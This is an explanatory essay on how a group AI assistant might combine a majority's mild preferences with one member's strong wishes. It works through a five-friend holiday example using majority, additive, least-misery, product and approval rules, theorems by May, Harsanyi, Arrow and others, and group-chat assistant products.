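# How AI assistants should weigh a majority's preferences against one person's strong wishes

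## The problem of one assistant choosing for several people

A group assistant is an AI system that makes or recommends one choice for several people, such as where a family eats, when a team meets, or what friends do on a free day. The group's members rarely want exactly the same thing, but the assistant still has to return one plan. It therefore has to decide how far most members' mild preference may override one member's strong one.

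For example, five friends (Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva) are on holiday together. They have one free day and three possible outings, and each of them rates every outing from 0 to 10.

| Member | Hike | Boat trip | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Ben | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Chloe | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Dev | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Eva | 0 | 5 | 6 |

Eva's itinerary already includes the museum visit. The assistant cancels it and books the hike for all five people because four of them prefer the hike.

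The booking has some merit because four people get their favourite outing, every member counts once, and the assistant can give its reason in a sentence that everyone understands. Eva's complaint is just as easy to understand. The boat trip would have left each of her four friends one point worse off and Eva five points better off. The museum would have left each of them two points worse off and her six points better off.

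A majority vote selects the hike, the highest total rating selects the boat trip, and a rule that protects the least satisfied member selects the museum. Reasonable people use all three methods. Nobody disputes the fifteen ratings, but they don't determine which method is right, so checking them again would not help.

### Options, rankings and ratings

The options are the hike, the boat trip and the museum. A member can express preferences as a ranking, which puts the options in order, or as a rating, which gives each one a number. Ana's ranking is hike, boat trip, museum, and Eva's is the reverse. A preference profile is the full set of members' rankings or ratings. The table shows one preference profile, and if only Dev changed his mind about the boat trip, it would be a different profile.

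Rankings show which option a member prefers, but not by how much. If Eva had given the hike 4 instead of 0, her ranking would be the same, so an assistant that collects only rankings cannot tell whether she would be a little bored on the trail or miserable. Ratings show the difference, but Ana's 6 for the museum and Eva's 6 may not stand for the same amount of enjoyment. A member who knows how the assistant will use the ratings also has a reason to push them towards the ends of the scale.

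An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes a preference profile and returns one choice for the group. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives the formal version for rankings. With members 1 to *n*, a set *A* of options and a ranking ≻ᵢ for each member *i*, the rule is a function

*f* : (≻₁, …, ≻ₙ) ↦ one option in *A*

that returns a winner for every possible profile. Adopting a rule is therefore a larger commitment than making one decision. An assistant that books the hike because four of five prefer it must also book the hike when the four would barely notice the difference, and when Eva's 0 stands for a heart condition. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs either another rule or exceptions to this one. The chapter also covers social welfare functions, which return a complete ranking for the group rather than a single winner. An assistant would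 want one of those if rain might close the trail.

Social choice theory studies such rules, and in particular which desirable properties a rule can combine. It goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century and took its modern form with Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* in 1951. It is known largely for paradoxes, such as majorities that run in a circle: most people prefer the first option to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, so no option beats all the others. The five friends don't have this problem, because the hike beats both the boat trip and the museum by four to one. Their case is hard because the majority's answer is clear but may still be wrong. Stanford's chapter, which lists a family's holiday assistant among its examples, treats the choice of rule as a value judgment, since different rules can give different winners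 from the same preferences.

### Three questions in one dispute

Ana and Eva could argue about the hike for an hour without noticing that they are arguing about different things.

They might disagree about what each member wants, which is a question of fact, though often a hard one. Eva's 0 could reflect a bad knee, a fear of heights, boredom or an attempt to get her way. If the assistant misread a 7 as a 0, it can correct the table, and few people would then object to the booking.

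How to combine the members' wishes is a separate question, and it remains open even when the assistant knows exactly what each of them wants. The assistant in the example knew about Eva's 0 and booked the hike anyway, so better measurement would not have helped her. Someone still has to judge how many mild preferences can fairly outweigh a strong one.

It also matters who chooses the rule for combining the ratings. If the friends, including Eva, had agreed at breakfast to go wherever most of them wanted, she would have much less to complain about, even though the ratings, the rule and the outing would be the same. But they made no such agreement. The rule came from the assistant's developer, from patterns in its training, or from whichever friend typed the request, and the friends may not know that the assistant applied a rule.

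People mix up these questions in conversation. When Ana says "Most of us wanted the hike," she correctly reports what the members want, but she may also assume that this settles how to combine their wishes. An assistant makes the same assumption if it gives the majority's preference as its reason for a booking. A request such as "find something that suits everyone" seems to be about tastes, but when nothing suits everyone, the assistant also has to choose a rule for combining them.

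### Two decades of group recommender systems

Computer scientists were working on how to combine people's preferences long before chatbots. Group recommender systems do this to recommend items to a group, and *Widening the Role of Group Recommender Systems with CAJO* (Ricci and Delić, 2025) looks back on more than twenty years of them. MusicFX (1998) chose a gym's music based on the tastes of whoever was exercising at the time. PolyLens (2001) recommended films to small groups. A system that Anthony Jameson described in 2004 helped people agree on what they wanted from a joint vacation.

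Some of these systems made a single recommendation, while others let members revise their preferences over several rounds. STSGroup, a 2018 chat-based system for tourists, came closest to today's products. It followed the group's discussion and took into account how members evaluated the places mentioned, how active each member was, and their mood. It could suggest both candidates and a final choice.

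None of these systems was widely used. Ricci and Delić, who have both built such systems, write that they "can even be labeled as failures" compared with the recommenders on shopping and social platforms. One reason they give is that researchers built most prototypes to answer a specific research question and never released them for others to develop. Another is that people were already making joint decisions in their messaging apps and had little reason to move to a dedicated platform. For both reasons, the field had little data to work with. Existing datasets almost never record what a real group chose or how the group as a whole rated its choice, so a method could perform well on synthetic groups without anyone knowing whether real friends would accept its advice.

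The other part of the explanation, in Ricci and Delić's view, is that researchers worked on the wrong problem. They tried to find an automatic way to make everybody happy, which is impossible, when they should have helped groups accept that. Members disagree even about what fairness means, sometimes sincerely and sometimes tactically, so a group also has to agree on how to make the decision.

This opinion paper is based on long experience of the field rather than a study of people who declined to use the software. Its claim about the wrong problem is the weaker of the two, because a system that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied can still be worth having if the alternative is forty messages and no booking. The claim about messaging apps is easier to test, and companies have since tested it.

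Ricci and Delić propose dividing the work among four roles, whose initials give the CAJO of the title. A Coach helps the group define the decision and agree on a process. An Arbiter keeps the process going, gives quiet members a chance to speak and makes sure the group has decided how to decide. An Oracle supplies suggestions and facts, including who would be dissatisfied with a given option. A Judge proposes the final choice by the criteria the group set at the beginning, and has to justify it and name the procedure that produced it. In this scheme, the assistant that booked the hike acted as a Judge with no criteria from the group. An Oracle would have told all five people before any booking that the hike leaves Eva at 0, and Ana and the others might well have switched to the boat.

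### Assistants in the group chat

Language models made special interfaces unnecessary, since members can write what they want in their own words. Since the summer of 2025, Continua, a company founded by former Google employee David Petrou, has offered a bot that people can add to their existing group chats, according to Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats*. Petrou said he wanted to fix a nuisance that arises when friends plan something together and each consults ChatGPT alone, then reports competing answers to the others.

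That October Microsoft (2025) introduced Groups, a shared session with its Copilot assistant for up to 32 people, and advertised that Copilot would summarise threads, propose options and tally votes. SiliconANGLE (2025) gave the example of travellers who ask for hotel suggestions and then have the assistant poll the group. A tally is already one way of combining preferences, even though it looks neutral. If each of the five friends names one favourite, the hike gets four votes, the museum one and the boat trip none. The result leaves out Eva's 0 and the fact that all five rank the boat trip second.

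ChatGPT's group chats followed on November 13, 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) gives as its first detailed example a weekend trip with friends, for which ChatGPT would help compare destinations, build an itinerary and write a packing list. It later mentions finding a restaurant "that fits everyone's tastes". OpenAI began in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, and a week later announced the extension to logged-in users of its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans worldwide. Members could invite up to twenty people by link. ChatGPT followed the conversation and replied only when the context called for it or someone mentioned it by name.

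ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory in a group chat, so if Eva had mentioned her fear of heights in private, it would neither reveal the fear to her friends nor consider it in the plan unless she repeated it in front of them. Members could write custom instructions for each chat, so a group could have set its own rule, such as never to book anything that one of them rates below 3. However, OpenAI presented the instructions as a way to add context or set a tone, and did not explain in its announcement what ChatGPT does when no restaurant fits everyone's tastes.

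Both products are being retired. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, users could no longer create or join new group chats from July 9, 2026, and existing ones become read-only after a transition. OpenAI called the feature a pilot, gave simplicity as its reason for ending it, and said it still wants ChatGPT to become more collaborative. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* announces that Copilot's group chat will end as accounts move to an updated version, and gives a similar reason, "streamlined, high-quality interactions".

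Both products required friends to leave the chat they already had, which fits Ricci and Delić's point about messaging apps. Axios had also reported during the ChatGPT pilot that most users preferred to talk to an AI one on one. The fit is only suggestive, though, because OpenAI's notice gives no usage figures.

OpenAI's next launches were mostly for work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list two for September 29, 2026: Space, where people share files and documents around a project, and Pages, documents that several people edit together, each using their own ChatGPT. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT just got a workplace and Microsoft should probably pay attention* describes Space as a shared workplace for coworkers, ChatGPT and AI agents. Those agents, which OpenAI calls dots, can work continuously on a user's behalf. Since October 28, some American subscribers have been able to text their dot, but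 a dot can exchange texts only with its owner, so it cannot join the friends' group chat. If the five planned their day on a shared Page, five copies of ChatGPT could edit one itinerary, each at a different member's request. The friends' wishes would still conflict, and the plan might end up reflecting whichever edit came last.

Smaller companies have continued to offer shared assistants. *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of the companion app Replika, opened Wabi to the public on October 19, 2026. People start a conversation for a particular activity and invite others, and Wabi can make a calendar inside the chat or help plan a trip. Users can also connect their email, calendars or financial accounts for certain tasks. *Zest launches AI restaurant concierge for group chats* (Laguilles, 2026) describes a service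 from Zest Maps that people add to a group text. It weighs the participants' tastes, suggests restaurants meant to suit everyone, and can book the table. Eva lost her museum visit because assistants like these can act on a plan as well as propose one.

Zest also learns members' preferences differently from ChatGPT's group chats. For existing users, it can draw on up to two years of dining history as well as stated preferences. This spares people from repeating their dislikes at every dinner, but past behaviour is an imperfect guide to preference. Stanford's chapter gives the example of a smart pantry that infers someone likes Doritos because they eat them whenever they are on offer, when the person is giving in to habit and would rather eat something healthier. Dining records are also an imperfect guide because many of the meals were group decisions. If Eva has gone along with her friends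 to the same steakhouse ten times, a system that treats visits as preferences will infer a strong liking for steak that she may not have.

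## Rules for turning several preferences into one choice

Even if the assistant has all fifteen ratings and every member rated honestly, it still has to use them to choose one outing. Each rule below does this with a short formula, where *r*ᵢ(*x*) is the rating that member *i* gives option *x*. For example, *r*ᵢ(hike) is 8 for Ana and 0 for Eva.

### Six rules and the same fifteen ratings

Majority rule compares the options in pairs. Option *x* beats option *y* if more members rate *x* above *y* than the other way round:

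#{*i* : *r*ᵢ(*x*) > *r*ᵢ(*y*)} > #{*i* : *r*ᵢ(*y*) > *r*ᵢ(*x*)}

where # is the number of members who fit the description. The hike beats both of its rivals by four to one, so the assistant books it.

The additive rule scores each option by the sum of its ratings, Σᵢ *r*ᵢ(*x*). The hike gets 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 0 = 32, the boat trip 33 and the museum 30, so the boat trip wins by one point. Averaging would give the same order, since it divides every sum by five.

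The least-misery rule scores each option by its lowest rating, minᵢ *r*ᵢ(*x*). The hike scores 0, the boat trip 5 and the museum 6, so the museum wins.

Another rule is to multiply the ratings, Πᵢ *r*ᵢ(*x*). This product is often named after the mathematician John Nash, whose solution to the bargaining problem maximises the product of the parties' gains. The boat trip gets 7⁴ × 5 = 12,005, the museum 6⁵ = 7,776 and the hike 8⁴ × 0 = 0. Low ratings matter more than in a sum, because raising one member's rating from 1 to 2 doubles an option's score, while raising it from 7 to 8 adds only a seventh.

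Felfernig, Atas and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithms for Group Recommendation*, list thirteen such functions for group recommender systems. Two of them need a threshold *t*, which someone has to set in advance. Approval voting counts the members who rate an option at *t* or higher:

#{*i* : *r*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *t*}

At a threshold of 8, the hike wins with four approvals. At 7, the hike and the boat trip tie with four each. At 6, the museum wins because all five members approve of it, and at 5 it ties with the boat trip. The members' feelings are the same in every case, and the result changes only because the developer sets a different threshold for what counts as good enough.

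"Average without misery" removes every option that any member rates at *t* or lower, then chooses the one with the highest average among the rest. A threshold from 0 to 4 removes the hike, and the boat trip wins with an average of 6.6. A threshold of 5 also removes the boat trip, which leaves the museum. A threshold of 6 removes every outing, so the assistant needs a fallback. The additive rule chooses the boat trip without a threshold. If Eva had rated the hike 2, however, the hike would have had the highest sum (34), and a threshold of 2 would have removed it.

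| Rule | Hike | Boat trip | Museum | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule (pairwise contests won) | 2 | 1 | 0 | Hike |
| Additive rule (sum) | 32 | 33 | 30 | Boat trip |
| Least-misery rule (lowest rating) | 0 | 5 | 6 | Museum |
| Product | 0 | 12,005 | 7,776 | Boat trip |
| Approval voting, threshold 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Hike |
| Approval voting, threshold 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | Museum |
| Average without misery, threshold 3 | removed | 6.6 | 6.0 | Boat trip |
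| Average without misery, threshold 5 | removed | removed | 6.0 | Museum |

The names of these rules can be misleading. Felfernig and colleagues use "Majority Voting" for a rule that assigns each option the rating most members gave it. Their pairwise majority rule is the Copeland rule, which scores each option by subtracting its losses from its wins.

Collecting ratings doesn't guarantee that strength of preference will count, either. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed choosing the option with the highest median grade. The medians here are 8, 7 and 6, so the hike wins. Changing Eva's 0 to a 7 wouldn't affect the medians. An assistant could also sort each option's ratings from highest to lowest and compare the options at any one position in that order. The hike wins at each of the first four positions, and the museum wins at the fifth, which is the least-misery rule.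 The boat trip has the highest sum but doesn't win at any position.

The rules disagree this much only when the group includes someone like Eva. Felfernig and colleagues work through a case with five travellers and ten destinations. The average favours Beijing and least misery favours New York, but the lowest rating is 3.2 for Beijing and 3.3 for New York, so hardly anyone would notice the difference.

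The assistant also can't settle the matter by copying what groups already do. *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles* (Emamgholizadeh, Delić and Ricci, 2023) studied 282 people in 79 groups who chose a travel destination together. A statistical model trained on other groups' choices predicted the outcome better than the standard rules did, which fits earlier findings that different groups combine preferences in different ways. Even a perfect prediction of the five friends' choice wouldn't show that it was fair to Eva.

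### When the majority and the sum disagree

Take two options, *x* and *y*. Suppose that *m* members prefer *x* and would each gain *g* points from having it instead of *y*, while *k* members prefer *y* and would each lose *l* points. Majority rule chooses *x* whenever *m* > *k*. The difference between the two sums is

Σᵢ *r*ᵢ(*x*) − Σᵢ *r*ᵢ(*y*) = *mg* − *kl*

so the additive rule chooses *y* whenever *kl* > *mg*. The sum therefore opposes the majority when both inequalities hold, or equivalently when

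*l* / *g* > *m* / *k* > 1.

If the majority is n times the size of the minority, each person in the minority must lose, on average, more than n times what each person in the majority gains.

If the group takes the boat trip instead of the hike, Eva gains 5 points and the four others lose 1 each, so the boat trip wins by 5 points to 4. If they visit the museum instead of the hike, Eva gains 6 points but the others lose 2 each, so the hike wins by 8 points to 6, as the majority prefers. The additive rule thus favors the boat trip over the hike for Eva's sake, but not the museum, which she likes best.

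A small change in Eva's score for the hike would change the result. If she had given it 1 instead of 0, it would have tied with the boat trip at 33, and if she had given it 2, it would have won. Under the product rule, the hike wins once she gives it 3, by 12,288 to 12,005. Under the least-misery rule, it wins once she gives it 7, since at 6 it only ties with the museum. Under majority rule, it wins whatever score she gives it.

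An individual also counts for less in a sum as the group grows, which Felfernig and colleagues list as a weakness of adding and averaging. With whole-number ratings from 0 to 10, one objector can lose at most 10 points and everyone who disagrees with her gains at least 1, so she can never outweigh more than nine people. In a group chat of twenty, the size that ChatGPT's group chats allowed, nineteen people with slight preferences would outweigh her however miserable she was. People who favor the additive rule because it takes account of Eva's strong wishes therefore have less reason to favor it in bigger groups.

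### Equal votes and the intense minority

The best-known argument for majority rule is a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952. It concerns a choice between two options in which each member votes for one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule returns a result for every possible combination of votes.
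- Anonymity: if members swap votes with one another, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every member switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is tied or ahead and some members switch to it while nobody leaves it, that option wins.

May proved that majority rule is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions, so anyone who wants another rule for such votes has to say which condition to give up. A permanent double vote for Eva would break anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority to replace an existing plan would break neutrality, and it wouldn't help her, because four out of five is more than two-thirds.

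May's theorem, however, applies to rules that take only votes as inputs. Eva has far more at stake than Ana in the choice between the hike and the boat trip, yet each of them counts as one vote. May left strength of preference out of the inputs, but he didn't show that it should be ignored. The additive rule also treats members alike, treats options alike and responds when someone's rating goes up. The theorem is therefore a strong argument for majority rule when the assistant has only votes, but a much weaker one when it has ratings it can trust.

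Some defenders of majority rule appeal to another result, Condorcet's jury theorem. If five people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, independently of one another, a majority of them will be right about 68 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to ask all five friends whether the trail will be dry. But the theorem doesn't apply to whether Eva should enjoy the trail, because her preference isn't a mistaken answer to a factual question.

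A more relevant defence of majority rule is that, over many decisions, it gives each member the highest expected satisfaction if everyone is equally likely to prefer either option and always has the same amount at stake. Under those assumptions, Eva would choose majority rule before the holiday began. In 2010, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey dropped the assumption of equal stakes and showed that the highest total satisfaction then comes from weighting each vote by what the voter stands to gain or lose. This weighted vote applies the additive rule. Eva's vote for the boat trip would count as 5 and the four votes for the hike as 1 each, so the boat trip would win by 5 to 4.

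The classic objection to majority rule also concerns unequal stakes. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl discussed it as the problem of intensity: a majority that slightly prefers one policy can defeat a minority that desperately wants another, and majority rule does not distinguish this from an ordinary defeat. Eva, as a minority of one with a strong preference, is in this position.

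Defenders of majority rule can reply that people with strong feelings have other ways to win. They can persuade people who care less, or trade their support on matters that are less important to them. Eva might accept Ana's choice of restaurant all week in return for the boat trip. This is a serious reply for a parliament that votes every week, but it is less convincing for five friends with one free day, who may have little to trade. It is weaker still when an assistant collects the votes in private and announces a winner, because the friends never get a chance to bargain. If Eva is also in the minority on most days, the assumption that everyone is equally likely to be in the majority fails too.

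Majority rule still has the practical advantage that, when there are only two options, no member can get a better result by voting against their real preference. Under the additive rule, members on both sides can gain by exaggerating how strong their preferences are.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The economist John Harsanyi offered a deeper reason for adding up preferences than convenience. His 1955 theorem is about lotteries, which Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, defines as probability distributions over the options. If the weather is uncertain, a booking is a lottery because it could lead to either a hike or an afternoon in the museum.

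Harsanyi assumed that each member's preferences between lotteries follow the axioms of expected utility theory, so each member compares lotteries by their average utility, weighted by probability. One of the axioms is independence. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* puts it, if one prospect is better than another, adding a chance of a third prospect to both does not change which is better.

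On this reading, the ratings describe attitudes to risk. Ana's 8, 7 and 6 mean that she is indifferent between the boat trip for certain and a coin toss between the hike and the museum. Eva's 0, 5 and 6 mean that she is indifferent between the boat trip for certain and a gamble with a one-in-six chance of the hike and a five-in-six chance of the museum.

Harsanyi assumed that the group's preferences follow the same axioms and added one link between the members and the group, called Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. Mongin (1994) states the conclusion as a formula. If *u*ᵢ is the utility of member *i*, then the group's utility must have the form

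*u* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b*

which is a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant.

If one plan is worth 10 to the group and another 20, a fair coin toss between them must be worth 15. For each member, the toss is likewise worth the midpoint between their own utilities for the two plans. Because of Pareto indifference, the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities, so whenever each member's utility is at the midpoint, the group's must be too. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant, meets this condition for every pair of plans.

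The least-misery rule, which picks the plan whose lowest individual score is highest, can override a preference that everyone shares. Suppose one plan gives Ana 10 and Eva 0, a second gives Ana 0 and Eva 10, and a third gives both of them 4. A coin toss between the first two gives each an expected score of 5, so both prefer the toss to the third plan. But either result of the toss leaves one of them with 0, so an assistant following the rule will book the third plan.

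Harsanyi's theorem in this form doesn't fix the weights *a*ᵢ, and the choice of outing in the running example depends on them. If Eva's ratings have weight *w* and everyone else's have weight 1, the hike scores 32, the boat trip 28 + 5*w* and the museum 24 + 6*w*. The hike wins if *w* is below 0.8, the boat trip if it is between 0.8 and 4, and the museum if it is above 4. The theorem therefore allows any of the three outings. Equal weights require a further premise. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* lists one, an axiom of impartiality, under which it makes no difference which person occupies which position. That axiom presupposes a common scale for comparing people's positions.

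The economist Amartya Sen doubted that the theorem had much to do with utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount that economists first acclaimed Harsanyi's results, and that Sen later criticised them as hardly relevant to social ethics. The utilities in the theorem represent choices between lotteries, and treating them as amounts of well-being is a further step. Two people might dislike the trail equally, but the more cautious one would refuse gambles that the other accepts, so their utilities would differ. Mongin proved a version of the theorem that covers many possible profiles instead of one, and argued that it answers at least one of Sen's major objections, though he left several questions of interpretation open.

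The economist Peter Diamond raised another objection in 1967, that the group shouldn't have to satisfy the independence axiom. If Ana and Eva want opposite things equally badly, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving Ana her way. But with equal weights, Harsanyi's premises imply that tossing a coin and giving Ana her way are equally good.

The more immediate problem for a group assistant is that the friends typed numbers from 0 to 10 into a chat, and nobody asked them about lotteries. Harsanyi's theorem is a good argument for adding up numbers based on people's preferences between lotteries, but it doesn't show that the friends' numbers are the right ones to add.

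### Priority for the worst-off member

The least-misery rule resembles John Rawls's difference principle, which judges social arrangements by how well the worst-off people do under them. Social choice theorists call the general form maximin, because it maximises the minimum. Rawls endorsed a refinement, leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off members, then the third-worst-off, and so on. If Eva had given the hike 6, the hike and the museum would tie on their lowest rating, and leximin would choose the hike because everyone else likes it better.

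Rawls was concerned with primary goods such as rights and income, not with how much people enjoy a day out, so his view doesn't automatically apply here, though the idea behind it does to some extent. Ana's pleasure in the hike doesn't make Eva's day better, and adding the two together assumes that one can make up for the other. Four friends who each give up a little still have a good day in the museum. People who expect to lose whenever the others mildly favour something may also stop coming along.

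The usual objection to the least-misery rule is that it can impose large losses on many people for a tiny gain to one. Eva rates the museum one point higher than the boat trip, and the other four each rate it one point lower. If those four had rated the boat trip 10, the rule would still choose the museum, though they would lose 16 points in total and Eva would only go from 5 to 6. It would make the same choice if there were four hundred of them. Felfernig and colleagues add that the winner may be something nobody hates and nobody really likes, and that in larger groups a minority may dictate the choice.

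A defender of least misery can answer that the objection is so persuasive because Eva isn't badly off at 5. If the boat trip made her seriously ill, few people would add up the others' enjoyment before changing the plan. This is a fair reply, but it only supports giving priority to people who are badly off in absolute terms. Least misery gives the same priority to whoever is worst off in the group, even if that person is having a lovely time.

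Rules that give low ratings extra weight, but not all the weight, fit the reply better. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism. It transforms each member's rating before adding them up, so that an extra point counts for more when the rating is low. With square roots, the score is Σᵢ √*r*ᵢ(*x*), which is about 11.3 for the hike, 12.8 for the boat trip and 12.2 for the museum. The boat trip wins, and the hike now comes last instead of second. Multiplying the ratings has a similar effect. Average without misery is a blunter compromise that rules out any option a member rates below a threshold but gives no extra weight to low ratings above it.

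These compromises only work if ratings have a meaningful zero. Deschamps and Gevers proved a theorem in 1978 for ratings that are comparable in level and in the size of each step but have no such zero. It requires the group ranking to be coherent for every possible set of ratings, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options only by their own ratings and treat members alike. Members who are indifferent between all the options must have no influence, and the person who is best off anyway must not always get his way. Any rule that meets these conditions is either leximin or agrees with the sum except perhaps when sums are tied. Square roots and products fall outside the theorem because they treat 0 as the point at which a member gets nothing from the outing. An assistant that uses them has to know that Eva would get nothing from an option she rates 0, and not just that it is her least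 favourite.

### A cycle among three destinations

So far the majority has had a clear preference, but with three or more options it may not. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are planning a later trip and rank three cities.

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lisbon | Rome | Vienna |
| Ben | Rome | Vienna | Lisbon |
| Chloe | Vienna | Lisbon | Rome |

Ana and Chloe prefer Lisbon to Rome, Ana and Ben prefer Rome to Vienna, and Ben and Chloe prefer Vienna to Lisbon. Whichever city the assistant books, two of the three friends would prefer the same alternative. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which the majority's preferences are circular even though each person's ranking is coherent.

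An assistant that asks about two cities at a time could unintentionally hide the cycle. If it starts with Lisbon against Rome, Lisbon wins and then loses to Vienna, so the friends go to Vienna. Starting with Rome against Vienna sends them to Lisbon, and starting with Vienna against Lisbon sends them to Rome. The result depends on the order of the questions, but each order would look like a fair vote to the friends.

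Cycles of this kind are not very common in small groups. Three people can rank three cities in 216 ways if nobody ranks two cities equally, and 12 of these, or about 6 per cent, produce a cycle. If all rankings are equally likely, the share rises with more people and more options. Rankings usually aren't equally likely, and even small departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer.

Some preferences rule out cycles. The five friends' outings form a line from strenuous to restful, running from the hike through the boat trip to the museum. Each friend has a favourite point on this line and likes outings less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that an odd number of members with such single-peaked preferences can never produce a cycle, and that the median member's favourite beats every other option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s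 Theorem* (2014) illustrates this with three bears who agree on warm porridge, and notes that single-peaked preferences can make compromise easier. They don't make it easier for the five friends, because the median member's favourite is the hike, at one end of the line. Black's theorem guarantees the group a consistent majority but does not help Eva.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It would be natural to look for a cleverer rule that uses rankings but avoids cycles. Arrow showed how little there is to find. His theorem concerns rules that take each member's ranking of the options and return a ranking for the whole group, and it uses five conditions:

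- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of complete and consistent individual rankings.
- Ordering: the result is always a complete and consistent ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto principle: if every member strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the group ranks *x* above *y*.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how the members rank *x* and *y* against each other.
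- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else prefers.

The theorem says that if there are more than two options, no rule satisfies all five.

Pairwise majority voting satisfies every condition except ordering, which it fails in the example of the three cities. The Borda count always produces an ordering but violates independence. With three options, each member gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to their second choice and 0 to their last. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe rank the outings hike, boat trip, museum, while Dev now agrees with Eva and both rank them boat trip, museum, hike. The boat trip wins with 7 points to the hike's 6. If Dev and Eva then move the museum to last place, the hike wins with 8 points to the boat trip's 7, even though nobody has changed their preference between the two.

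That looks like a defect, and Dev and Eva could exploit it by pretending to like the museum, but it also lets the Borda count draw a hint of strength from rankings alone. Stanford's chapter describes a weaker version of independence, which the Borda count satisfies, that allows the result to depend on how many options a member places between *x* and *y*. A member who puts another option between the boat trip and the hike may well feel more strongly about the choice between them than one who doesn't. But the hint is faint. With the friends' original rankings, the hike wins with 8 points to 5 for the boat trip and 2 for the museum, because Eva can express only that the hike comes last.

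Arrow's theorem shows that no rule based on rankings can be guaranteed to meet the five conditions for every group an assistant will serve. Group decisions are still possible, and some rules work in particular cases. For the five friends, majority rule gives a consistent ranking: hike, boat trip, museum. A related theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite covers rules that return only a winner, and concerns whether people can gain by misreporting their preferences.

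### What comparable ratings require

The additive and least-misery rules fall outside Arrow's theorem because they use more than rankings. Arrow knew that people feel more or less strongly, but he thought it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's, so he excluded that information from his rules. If the three friends rate the cities and the ratings are added, the cycle disappears, because totals can always be ordered from highest to lowest. For example, if Ana gives Lisbon 10, Rome 6 and Vienna 5, and Ben and Chloe each give their cities 7, 6 and 5 in order of preference, Lisbon gets 21 points and the other two get 18 each.

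Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility remains even with numerical ratings if each member's ratings have their own unit and starting point, like temperatures from thermometers with different scales. Other rules become possible when ratings can be compared between people, and different rules need different kinds of comparison. One way to find out what a rule needs is to relabel Eva's scale without changing her feelings and see whether the choice changes.

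| Rule | What must be comparable between members | A relabelling that changes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | Nothing | None that keeps Eva's order |
| Additive rule | The size of one point | Halve all of Eva's ratings: the hike wins, 32 to 30.5 |
| Least-misery rule | The level that a rating stands for | Add 3 to all of Eva's ratings: the boat trip wins, 7 to 6 |
| Product | The meaning of 0 | Add 8 to all of Eva's ratings: the hike wins, 32,768 to 31,213 |

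Halving Eva's ratings allows for the possibility that she spreads her numbers more widely than her friends do. This can change which outing has the highest sum, but not which has the highest product, because every outing's product halves. Adding 3 to her ratings allows for the possibility that she is a harsh marker. This can change the choice under least misery, but not under the sum, because all three outings gain the same 3 points. Approval voting and average without misery have a different requirement, a threshold that means the same to everyone.

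The additive rule also assumes that all steps on the scale are equal. If the friends' enjoyment rose with the square of their ratings, so that the step from 7 to 8 was worth fifteen times the step from 0 to 1, the hike would have the highest total, 256 to the boat trip's 221. Least misery would still choose the museum, because it depends only on which rating is lowest.

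## Measuring how strongly each person feels, and the incentive to exaggerate

The rules that spared Eva the hike all required more information than her ranking. So far we have assumed that her ratings and her friends' are available, honest and on a common scale. An assistant in a real group chat has to collect those ratings, and the friends may have reasons to mislead it.

### Ratings, messages, past choices and silence

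The most direct method is to ask each member how much they would like each outing, from 0 to 10. This takes a minute and shows small differences, but people use such scales differently. One person gives an 8 to anything pleasant, while another saves it for the best day of the year. Labelling the ends of the scale helps a little. If 0 means "I would rather stay at the hotel" and 10 means "as good as any day out this year", Ana's 8 and Eva's 6 are at least measured against the same two points.

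Most groups of friends would rather chat than fill in a form. In *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems*, Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2025) see this as an opportunity to use language models, which can turn informal remarks into preferences. Messages also contain reasons, which ratings leave out. But the assistant may end up measuring how much people write instead of how strongly they feel. If Ana sends twelve messages about the trail and Eva sends one that reads "not sure about the hike tbh", a summary of the chat will mostly be about the trail. Lubos and colleagues warn that language models may over-represent dominant opinions in this way. Writing style is misleading too, since some people exaggerate, saying they would "literally die" of a dull afternoon, and others understate serious distress, describing a panic attack as "not ideal".

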